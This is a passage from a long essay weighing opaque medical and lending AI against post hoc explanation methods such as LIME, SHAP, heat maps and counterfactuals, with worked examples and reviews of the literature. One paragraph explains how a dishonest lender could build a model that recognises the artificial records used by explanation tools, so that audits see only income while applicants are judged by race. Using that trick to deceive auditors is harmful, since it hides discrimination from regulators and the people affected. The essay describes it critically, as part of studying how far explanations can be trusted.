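The opaque model now finds 25 more sick people but raises 950 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra person found. That trade-off is probably worthwhile if an alarm leads to a second blood test, but not if it leads to surgery. If both models had a specificity of 90%, the opaque one would find more sick people without raising more false alarms.

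The hospital also needs to know what happens to the extra 25 patients. Finding them early does them little good if no treatment works, or if their doctors would have noticed the disease a week later anyway. And the hospital needs enough cases to be confident that the difference between the models is real. In a study with only 100 sick people, one model would miss about five and the other about ten, a gap that chance could easily produce.

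### London's conditions

London doesn't think a high score on one dataset is enough. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and London wants developers to state just as clearly what a model is for. London also wants hospitals to avoid using it for anything else until someone has tested it for that purpose. London draws the same lesson from the asthma case, where a model that correctly forecast deaths under standard care was a poor guide to who needed treatment.

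Developers should test the model on several datasets from the range of settings where people will use it, and find out under what conditions it fails. Before doctors rely on it, a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start, should compare it with standard care. The trial should measure outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or complications. If doctors already do the model's task, researchers should measure the doctors' accuracy too.

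The hospital should then keep checking the model. Véliz and colleagues give an invented example of what can go wrong if it doesn't. A model learns, correctly, that a doubtful scan from a patient who lives near a toxic factory often means serious cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model now overestimates how serious these patients' cancers are, and some have surgery they don't need. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the error, since it is hard to tell after surgery that a tumour would never have caused trouble.

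These conditions make London's position much more demanding than the slogan that accuracy matters more than explanation. Sepsis Watch met only some of the conditions when its developers described it in 2019, since all its published results came from one hospital. London's argument is also specifically about fields like medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy, and doesn't address the claim that people such as CK are owed reasons when a company turns them down.

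### Computational reliabilism

London shows that doctors often rely on things they can't explain, but a sceptic might reply that they often shouldn't. The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a theory of why relying on an opaque program can be justified. It draws on process reliabilism, an approach to knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is there, even if they don't know how eyes work.

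In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies this to algorithms and calls it computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means good enough for the purpose at hand.

Reliability in this sense is a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, including new ones. A good record is evidence of this tendency, but an unreliable algorithm could also have one by luck. Durán therefore looks for three types of evidence, called reliability indicators.

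Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, data handling and code quality. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses of radiation, had poor technical performance. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from injuring someone.

**Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether the algorithm uses sound knowledge of its subject. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers searched for existing drugs that might help patients using a system called BenevolentAI, which picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system worked from a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán thinks this gave its suggestion more support than a correlation alone would have.

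Durán uses the term **social construction of reliability** for the way a community of experts tests and argues about an algorithm's results. The term does not mean that reliability is a matter of opinion. For example, after researchers proposed baricitinib, other scientists warned that it might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory work supported their belief in the drug.

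None of this evidence requires anyone to follow the algorithm's computation. Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies the theory to medicine, using the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can be justified in trusting a dose because the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program that explained the first would be a better basis for trust, because staff would then need a reason to trust the second program.

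They claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they also list transparency as a reliability indicator and at one point call it necessary but not sufficient. Véliz and colleagues note that these positions are hard to reconcile.

A more practical problem is that the theory gives no rule for combining the indicators. Durán admits that they can conflict and that their relative weight is an open question. A hospital considering a model with excellent test results but no scientific rationale would get no clear answer, though it would get a useful list of questions and a warning that the answers may not hold elsewhere. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, its recommendations matched those of local doctors in only a fraction of cases.

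### A network said to recognise criminals

Durán's example of an accurate but unreliable algorithm is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. They gave it more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network learned to sort the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%.

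The figure is an AUROC of 0.954, which measures how well the network ranks the photographs. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network labels 95% of faces correctly, but it is still a very high score.

Wu and Zhang also checked whether the network could have produced this result by memorising chance patterns in the data. When they assigned the two labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. The network had therefore probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but the check couldn't show that the difference had anything to do with crime.

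Durán argues that this network's output doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social judgements, and the network used no knowledge of the psychology or social causes of crime. It did well on some measures of technical performance but had almost nothing else in its favour. Under computational reliabilism, a high score is therefore not proof of reliability.

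It is less clear that Durán's own definition supports this verdict. Suppose the network had also correctly identified convicted people in new photographs from dozens of countries. It would then have given true outputs most of the time, with or without a theory of crime. The best reply is that the missing theory is a reason to expect the success not to last. If nobody can think of a good reason why faces should reveal convictions, a high score on one collection of photographs most likely results from how the researchers put it together. Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set.

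Doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked, but researchers can test a drug by choosing at random who takes it, which tends to even out other differences between the two groups of patients. They can't study criminality this way because they can't choose at random who becomes a criminal.

Durán also uses the example to argue against transparency. Knowing exactly which facial features the network used would still give no evidence that those features reveal criminality. That is true, but inspecting the network might have exposed a mistake. If it had turned out to rely on collars or lighting, for example, the claim about faces would have failed. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of post hoc explanation could argue this.

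### When the doctor and the system disagree

Even if a doctor is justified in believing an output, it may not be obvious what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who agree completely about the risk can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics immediately to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

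Durán and Jongsma conclude that even when an output is reliable, doctors still have to weigh it with the patient before making a decision. Véliz and colleagues reply that facts and values are not always easy to separate. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the doctor and patient can't see those assumptions, they can't tell whether the patient shares them.

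The case is harder when the doctor thinks the output is wrong. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) imagines a specialist who recommends one treatment while a neural network recommends another. The specialist could ask a colleague to defend a different opinion, but can't question the network. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, the specialist or the network.

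This answer can be right on average and still leave a lot of room for improvement. Suppose a doctor and a system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients. The system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 260 patients. The system will be right in 180 of these cases and the doctor in 80.

A doctor who always defers will get 900 diagnoses right, compared with 800 alone. But the system is right in only 69% of these disagreements, compared with 90% of all cases. If the doctor could pick out half of the 80 patients the system got wrong, without overruling it when it was right, the total would rise to 940. The overall error rates don't show which patients those are. A further test might help, and so might knowing which facts the system relied on.

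Hatherley adds that it is often unclear whether the system or the doctor is more reliable. A system may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in one town, in one ethnic group or among patients with one disease. A patient may belong to several of these groups, with no obvious reason to rely on one group's comparison over another's. Hatherley also thinks researchers have often exaggerated their evidence that systems outperform experts. This objection is weaker for tasks where good trials show that the system has a large and consistent advantage.

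One response is to test the doctor and the system together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend computational reliabilism to such teams. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if its errors, L<sub>team</sub>, are lower than those of either member working alone:

L<sub>team</sub> < min(L<sub>human</sub>, L<sub>AI</sub>)

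If the doctor gets 20% of cases wrong and the system gets 10% wrong, the two together have to get fewer than 10% wrong. Ferrario and colleagues treat a history of such results as another indicator of reliability.

They acknowledge the limits of complementarity as a measure. A team that is wrong 40% of the time achieves it if its members would be wrong 45% and 50% of the time alone. The team can do well overall but badly for some group of patients, and the gain may not be worth the doctor's extra time. Doctors also can't use the measure to decide what to do about the patient in front of them, because researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers. But it does show whether patients get better decisions when doctors use the system, which is what a hospital manager should want to know.

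### Measuring people without asking how they decide

A doctor's judgement is partly opaque too. London points out that doctors constantly treat patients who differ from those in clinical trials, and have to guess how age or another illness will change the effect of a drug. They often can't say exactly what they based the guess on, and an equally qualified doctor might guess differently. When they do give reasons, they may be rationalising a decision they made in some other way.

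Forensic science has faced this problem openly. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print and decides whether the same finger made both. The examiner can point out similarities, but the decision is a matter of judgement. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised the White House, suggested testing such methods with black-box studies.

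*Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes how researchers in these studies give examiners pairs of samples and ask whether each pair has the same source. The researchers, who alone know the answers, count how often examiners are right, how often they agree with each other and how often they give the same answer when shown the same pair again. The researchers can measure all of this without knowing how the examiners reached their decisions.

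A large study of this kind in 2011 tested 169 fingerprint examiners. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, which the researchers had designed to represent difficult comparisons. Examiners wrongly declared a match about 0.1% of the time when the prints came from different people. They wrongly ruled out a match about 7.5% of the time when the prints came from the same person. An examiner who reports a match is therefore much less likely to be wrong than one might expect of a judgement, but examiners can wrongly rule out a suspect's print fairly often.

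Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 of the examiners 25 fingerprint pairs each to compare again about seven months later. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". A typical computer model with fixed parameters would have repeated all its decisions, including its mistakes.

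Researchers have found similar error rates among people who compare bullets. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports on 173 examiners who made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets, the estimated error rates were 0.656% for false matches and 2.87% for false exclusions. But 80% of examiners made no such errors with bullets, and a small number made most of the mistakes.

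A court that hears from one examiner wants to know that person's error rate, and the average across examiners may be a poor guide to it. Identical copies of a model don't differ in this way. Examiners can also keep their error rates low by answering "inconclusive" in the hardest cases, and an AI developer could do the same with a model that sometimes declines to answer. A comparison of error rates should therefore include how many cases each person or system left undecided.

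These studies show that a profession can rigorously test judgement that remains opaque. They don't show that the results settle every question a court might have. A lawyer can still ask a fingerprint examiner which features seemed to match in a particular case, and call another examiner who disagrees.

### Whether AI faces a double standard

If people accept opaque judgement from doctors and fingerprint examiners, it may seem unfair to reject it from machines. John Zerilli and colleagues argue this in detail. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli's group rejects the assumption that medical AI should be more transparent than people normally have to be, and denies that anyone can effectively inspect how a person reaches a decision.

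Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is sometimes right, with algorithms held to a higher standard of transparency than people. Hatherley defends a similar conclusion about systems that developers update. After an update, a system may give a patient a different diagnosis from the one it gave an earlier patient with identical details, and the doctor may have no idea why. A human expert who changed their advice could answer questions about the change. Hatherley adds that small changes to a model can have large and unexpected effects, that users tend to over-rely on models, and that one model can influence millions of decisions.

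Hatherley accepts that people can cause the same trouble. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, official advice about protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and many doctors became confused and distrustful.

If Zerilli and colleagues are right that people can't reliably report how they decide, asking a doctor for reasons is less informative than it seems. A model is in one respect easier to examine, because a researcher can change one fact about a patient and run the model again, but can't make a doctor forget the patient. Still, a doctor's answer can be useful without being a perfect account of their thinking. If a doctor says they suspected sepsis because of a high temperature, a nurse who knows that the thermometer was broken can correct them.

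The point about scale is stronger, because a doctor with a bad habit harms only that doctor's own patients, while a fault in a widely used model can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once. This is a good reason to demand more evidence about the model than about any one doctor, but it is a reason to demand an explanation only if testing alone would be likely to miss the fault.

### Who holds the view now

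The European Society for Organ Transplantation recently took a position close to London's. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, after clinicians, data scientists, ethicists, patients and others agreed on it through discussion. They argue that trust in AI should depend on "performance, not promise", and that developers should report results for different groups of patients and say where predictions are less reliable. Over time, they suggest, the most convincing evidence would be that a tool leads to better outcomes or decisions than current practice.

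The society is cautious about explanations because they can make doctors more confident in a system that is wrong. Kourounis and colleagues say explainability should not be "a substitute for robust validation", but they don't reject it. They mention that methods for showing which facts influenced a prediction have been promising in transplantation. They also want doctors to know what data a tool's developers used and what weaknesses the tool has.

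The view also has supporters outside medicine. Doboszewski and Elder defend the use of opaque models by the Event Horizon Telescope, the network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. The astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse it. An image they published in 2025, for example, used observations from 2021. Neural networks could speed up the analysis.

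Doboszewski and Elder would trust such a network if its developers trained it on a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, kept track of possible biases and tested it on objects that astronomers had already studied by other means. For a new use, such as producing sharper images than anyone has obtained before, its results should also agree with those of independent methods. If these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to insist that the network be explainable.

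One of their examples shows why the conditions matter. Researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contained from just one of its galaxies, and it came within about 10% of the right answer. However, a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another. Testing easily revealed the failure, but the reason was much harder to find because nobody could tell what the network had learned.

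Another argument for this view is that explanation is sometimes impossible. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) model explanation as a search. The listener shares some of the explainer's concepts, and the explainer has to find one of these and connect the new idea to it. For example, an engineer might explain to a doctor a model that combines many decision trees by comparing it to seeking several second opinions, if the engineer realises that the doctor would find this familiar.

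The model makes generous assumptions. Both parties are honest and want the explanation to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and every concept the explainer knows connects directly to every other. The explainer doesn't know which concepts the listener shares and has to try them one at a time. The expected number of attempts is then

E(T) = N<sub>R</sub> / (N<sub>K</sub> + 1)

An explainer with 300 concepts needs 10 attempts on average if the listener shares 29 of them, and 100 if the listener shares only two.

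Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they hoped. If they begin with no idea how much they share, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success, the second about one in three and the tenth about one in 11. If the explanation is worth the time of ten attempts, it is sensible to give up by the tenth, even though they may still share a concept they haven't found.

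This proves less than the title suggests, because it shows that explanation can fail between ideal parties, not that it usually will. It is also about conveying a new idea, and many professionals need something simpler. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a fast heart rate raised a sepsis score already understands heart rates and scores.

Truong and colleagues also have reservations about their result. They call trust an "inferior substitute" for explanation, because someone who accepts a claim on trust can't adapt it to a new situation or pass it on properly. They recommend that developers build track records in particular fields that others can verify, much as people came to trust calculators because they consistently gave correct answers. They are especially worried about large language models, whose fluent but wrong explanations can win people's trust and so make them less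 likely to ask for real ones.

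## The view that an opaque model can be explained after the fact

A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy can add a second program to explain the outputs. People who favour this approach hope to keep that accuracy while giving doctors, applicants and regulators some account of the model. Several popular methods run the model on altered inputs and summarise how its outputs change, so they don't need access to its parameters.

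### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. It produces the list in five steps:

1. Describe the case by features that a person can recognise, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image.
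2. Make thousands of copies of the case with some features removed at random, and run the opaque model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, π, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the opaque model's outputs on these copies.
5. Show the user those features and their weights.

If f is the opaque model and g the simple one, step 4 makes this sum over all the copies z as small as possible, with a limit on how many features g can use:

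Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Someone has to decide how quickly π shrinks, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a sepsis model ignores temperature up to 38.5°C and adds 20 points to the risk above that. For a patient at 37.5°C, LIME will give temperature no weight if it considers only very similar patients, but some weight if it includes less similar ones. Both results are true of the model, but the doctor will see only one. The copies are also random, so a second run can produce a slightly different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

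Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can fail when the opaque model behaves in a complicated way even near the case being explained. It can also fail when the explanation uses the wrong kind of feature. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of important patches won't explain why, because every patch is sepia. The researchers suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the opaque one and telling the user the result.

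"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on simple models that used at most ten features per case, so that the features that mattered were known. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is encouraging, though LIME explains a model by imitating it with a simple one, and simple models should be the easiest to imitate this way.

A stronger example in LIME's favour is a program that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On pages from other websites, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but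 better on the new pages, at 69.0%. The held-out test had favoured the program that did worse on new pages, and LIME's explanation, though approximate, was good enough to show why.

### SHAP: sharing a prediction among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It adapts the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members.

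Suppose a model's average prediction is a 10% risk, which is its best guess about a patient before it has any inputs. With input A alone it predicts 20%, with input B alone 16%, and with both 40%. The two inputs together add 30 points, but the amount that each one adds depends on which comes first. SHAP takes the average over every possible order:

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
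|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| B, then A | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 17 | 13 |

SHAP therefore credits A with 17 points and B with 13. With M inputs, the share of input i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction from those inputs alone. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

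Lundberg and Lee prove that only these shares meet three conditions. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A missing input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's share doesn't fall. This is a good argument that the division is fair, but it doesn't show that a doctor needs a fair division.

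The calculation also depends on how the software fills in missing inputs, since most models can't run with gaps. Suppose half of all patients have both A and B, the other half have neither, and the model uses only A. It predicts 30% for patients with A and 10% for the rest, so its average is 20%. A patient with both is therefore 10 points above average. One version of SHAP fills each gap with values from patients in general, and it gives A all 10 points and B none. Another version uses only patients who match the inputs already known. Everyone with B also has A, so knowing B alone raises the prediction to 30%, and each input gets 5 points.

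Sarpong and Commey write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the two versions of feature attribution agree only when the inputs are independent. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's formula contains birthplace needs the version that gives no credit to unused inputs, because the other could credit birthplace even if the model never uses it.

### Heat maps for images

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Some programs calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover one patch at a time and run the model again.

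*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* recommends heat maps mainly for discovering that a model is relying on the wrong part of its input. It cites a review of programs that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays, many of which relied on irrelevant parts of the image. Some used a marker outside the lungs that showed staff had taken the X-ray with a portable machine, which usually means the patient is very ill.

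A map that highlights the right place is less informative. If it highlights a shadow on the lung, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the model treated the shadow as a tumour or a scar, or just responded to its brightness.

Heat maps often highlight the wrong place too. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven methods on X-rays showing 10 common conditions. The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the signs of disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. When a map highlights the wrong place, a doctor can't tell from that map alone whether it misrepresents the model or correctly shows the model using the wrong evidence.

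### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, as in "with a higher income you would have been approved". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using these for automated decisions, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future.

Software finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision. Suppose a lender requires 100 points and an applicant has 92. Each extra €1,000 of yearly income adds 2 points, and each €1,000 of debt repaid adds 4. The applicant could earn €4,000 more a year or repay €2,000. The second change is smaller in euros, but a person with no savings might find it easier to work longer hours, so the developer has to decide how to measure the size of a change.

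One big advantage of counterfactuals over LIME's lists is that anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual exactly. If the lender enters the higher income and the model approves the loan, the explanation is true of the model, however complicated the model is.

### What the numbers do not mean

In the Shapley example, the 17 points attributed to A are an average over two orders. They describe how the model reaches its prediction, so they don't show that A causes 17 points of the patient's risk. They also differ from the amount by which the prediction would fall without A, which is 24 points, from 40% to 16%.

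*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how explaining a good model can mislead. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a reading is unusual. Suppose normal pressure is 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 80. A reading of 140 is then high for the younger patient and normal for the older one. SHAP may report that being 80 lowered the older patient's risk, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that old age protects people from the disease.

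Haufe and colleagues find that LIME, counterfactuals and most versions of SHAP all assign importance to inputs like age in this example, and they regard this as a failure of the methods. That seems too harsh if the question is about the model, because the model does use age, and entering a different age would change the score. But the objection holds when someone uses the list of important inputs to learn about the disease or choose a treatment. Readable models have the same problem. The pneumonia model rated asthma as protective, so even a perfect SHAP description of it could have misled a doctor about who needed intensive care.

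Counterfactual explanations are just as easy to misread. One might show that a patient's sepsis score would be lower if their temperature were normal. A drug that brings down the fever would then lower the score, but it wouldn't cure the infection.

### The case against

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that regulators shouldn't require medical AI to come with after-the-fact explanations. Their main objection is that developers fit the explaining program to the opaque model's outputs, so the reasons the program gives may not be the ones that produced the prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because doctors will think they understand the model better when they don't.

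They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which would make a sensible doctor suspicious. Explanations may also do little to help establish who was responsible for a mistake, particularly when a system has several opaque parts and an investigator has to piece together an approximate account of each. If regulators approved only models that are easy to approximate, patients might lose the benefit of more accurate ones.

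The charge of mimicry is fair against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one, but less fair against a counterfactual that someone has checked by running the model itself. Babic and colleagues recommend letting doctors and patients change the inputs and see what happens to the output, which is how people would find a counterfactual by hand. So their real objections, which are good ones, are to summaries that users can't check and to regulators who would accept such a summary in place of a clinical trial. They make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where they would use an interpretable model from the start even if it were less accurate.

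Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published a similar critique in 2021, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. One of its points, as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) recount in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, is that explaining how a model reached its output doesn't show that anyone should believe the output. A heat map that highlights the part of the lung a radiologist would have checked anyway may therefore make the radiologist more confident in the output, even though the model could have used the right part of the image and still be wrong.

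Some heat maps can reassure people about a model that has learned nothing. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of heat-map methods in which researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers. The maps should have changed completely, but some methods produced maps that depended only on the image.

### Disagreement and manipulation

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that the same researchers compared six explanation methods on four tasks. The median similarity between two methods' rankings of the inputs to one prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

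Two methods can give different results without either being wrong, as the two versions of SHAP did for input B. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to make misleading ones less likely. This may help if the differences come from random sampling. But averaging the two versions of SHAP would give A 7.5 points and B 2.5, which answers neither of the questions the versions were designed to answer.

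Because explanation methods can disagree, a lender that prefers not to mention an applicant's neighbourhood can try several and use one that leaves it out. A dishonest lender could also design its model to produce a false explanation. LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on artificial records, which often look odd, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The lender could build a model that recognises odd records and judges them by income, but judges real applicants by race. The explanation would then mention only income. For image models, Sarpong and Commey cite research showing that someone can alter an input to produce almost any heat map while barely changing the prediction.

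An explanation from a party with something to hide is therefore weak evidence, unless someone independent can run the model on real cases.

### Three claims in defence

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but argue they are useful anyway. (Hatherley also co-wrote the defence of interpretable medical AI discussed earlier.) They make three main claims.

They argue first that an approximation can give people functional understanding, which includes the ability to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs do. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. They also point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. This is a good reply to the idea that only a perfect copy of a model can teach anyone about it, since passengers can find their way with an underground railway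 map that distorts distances.

Passengers know that the map distorts distances, but a doctor reading a LIME list usually doesn't know where it stops matching the model. The argument therefore supports explanations whose accuracy someone has measured and disclosed. It also doesn't answer the objection from Ghassemi and colleagues, since a doctor may be able to predict exactly a model's output for a patient without knowing whether that output is right.

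The claim that explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate rests mainly on a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. Hatherley and colleagues say only that this can happen under some conditions, which one good study is enough to establish. But a hospital needs to know whether explanations will help with its own tool, and Hatherley and colleagues mention other experiments in which explanations made teams worse. Heat maps could plausibly help if a model's mistakes tend to come with strange maps, such as one centred on a portable-machine marker, because doctors can learn to overrule the model in those cases, but not if the maps look equally sensible when the model is wrong.

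The third claim, that explanations help clinicians justify their decisions, is the weakest. Hatherley and colleagues concede that an explanation may not justify the model's output. They think it can still be part of a doctor's case for acting on the output, alongside information about the model's reliability and what Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call institutional explanations. These explain, for example, why anyone should trust the company and how it worked with the tool's users.

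In that combination, though, the reliability record provides most of the support. A list of inputs strengthens the doctor's case only if it adds something about the particular patient. It would do so for the patient with the panic attack if it showed that the racing heart had raised the score. If it only repeats symptoms the doctor had already noticed, it makes the decision look better supported without adding any evidence. Such a list is still tempting because, as CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* points out, doctors remain legally responsible for decisions they base on a model.

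Hatherley and colleagues also note that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. A manager might reject a proposal out of self-interest but truthfully say that there is no money for it. They admit that finding the money wouldn't change the manager's mind. A rejected borrower given this kind of justification could spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

### Measuring faithfulness

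Researchers have tried to settle these arguments by measuring how faithful an explanation is, but the measures disagree too.

A common test of a heat map replaces the pixels the map ranks highest and records how quickly the model's score falls. Picard and colleagues ran this test on more than 15 heat-map methods and found that the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the choice of replacement, such as black or noise. They prove that the problem arises even for a model that is just a weighted sum.

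Two tests of which pixel matters more to a model's output can give opposite answers. Suppose the output is x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub>, where x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are pixel values, and an image has x<sub>1</sub> = 10 and x<sub>2</sub> = 1. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by only 3. But if the tester instead adds the same small amount to each pixel in turn, the second changes the output three times as much as the first.

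Tests of shorter explanations, which just name the inputs that mattered, have a similar problem. Let s(x) be the model's score for a case, s(only R) its score with just the named inputs R, and s(without R) its score with those inputs removed. Two popular measures are

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(without R)

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the named inputs are enough to produce the model's score, and high comprehensiveness, because the score depends on them. Suppose a patient's record mentions a fever twice, and a model gives a risk of 80% if the record contains either entry and 10% if it contains neither. An explanation that names only one entry has a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is very poor, because the risk stays at 80% when that entry is removed and the other remains.

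Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) conclude in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that "faithful" is an incomplete description of an explanation. People have to say what an explanation claims about the model before anyone can test it, and the right claim depends on what they will use the explanation for.

American lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, and this duty remains even though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms in 2025. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of SHAP that compares the applicant with someone the bank would approve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the comparison should be with someone who only just passes, because applicants want to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with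 a much stronger applicant.

A harder problem arises when two weaknesses matter only in combination. In this example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone:

| Weakness | Share under SHAP | Fall in the score if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
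| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and credit inquiries. If the figure for existing credit were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either problem in the notice. Ranking the weaknesses by the last column doesn't always work either. If a lender applies a single penalty for having either of two weaknesses, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting just one, so neither would seem to matter.

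### Which purposes such explanations can serve

Post hoc explanations are most useful to a bank or developer looking for faults in its own model. Even *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which doubts that current methods are a good basis for trustworthy AI, grants that they have helped people debug models. If SHAP suggests that a model relies on postcodes, a bank's staff can retrain it without them and see what happens, so it matters less that the explanation was approximate. But an explanation that shows no fault doesn't prove that the model has none. Hatherley and colleagues cite research suggesting that these methods can miss misleading patterns, and a fault is easiest to find when someone already suspects it.

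A checked counterfactual is probably the best of the four kinds of explanation for a person contesting a decision, as CK did, as long as a court or regulator can also run the model. SHAP can help a lender list its principal reasons if the lender can defend the comparison it used.

A list or heat map may help doctors check a recommendation by revealing that the model relied on something they know to be irrelevant, though running the model again with that input changed would be a more direct check. Doctors should give very little weight to an explanation just because it looks sensible. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that doctors' trust should rest on validation and on studies of how a model affects decisions, which is the right priority if a hospital can't do everything.

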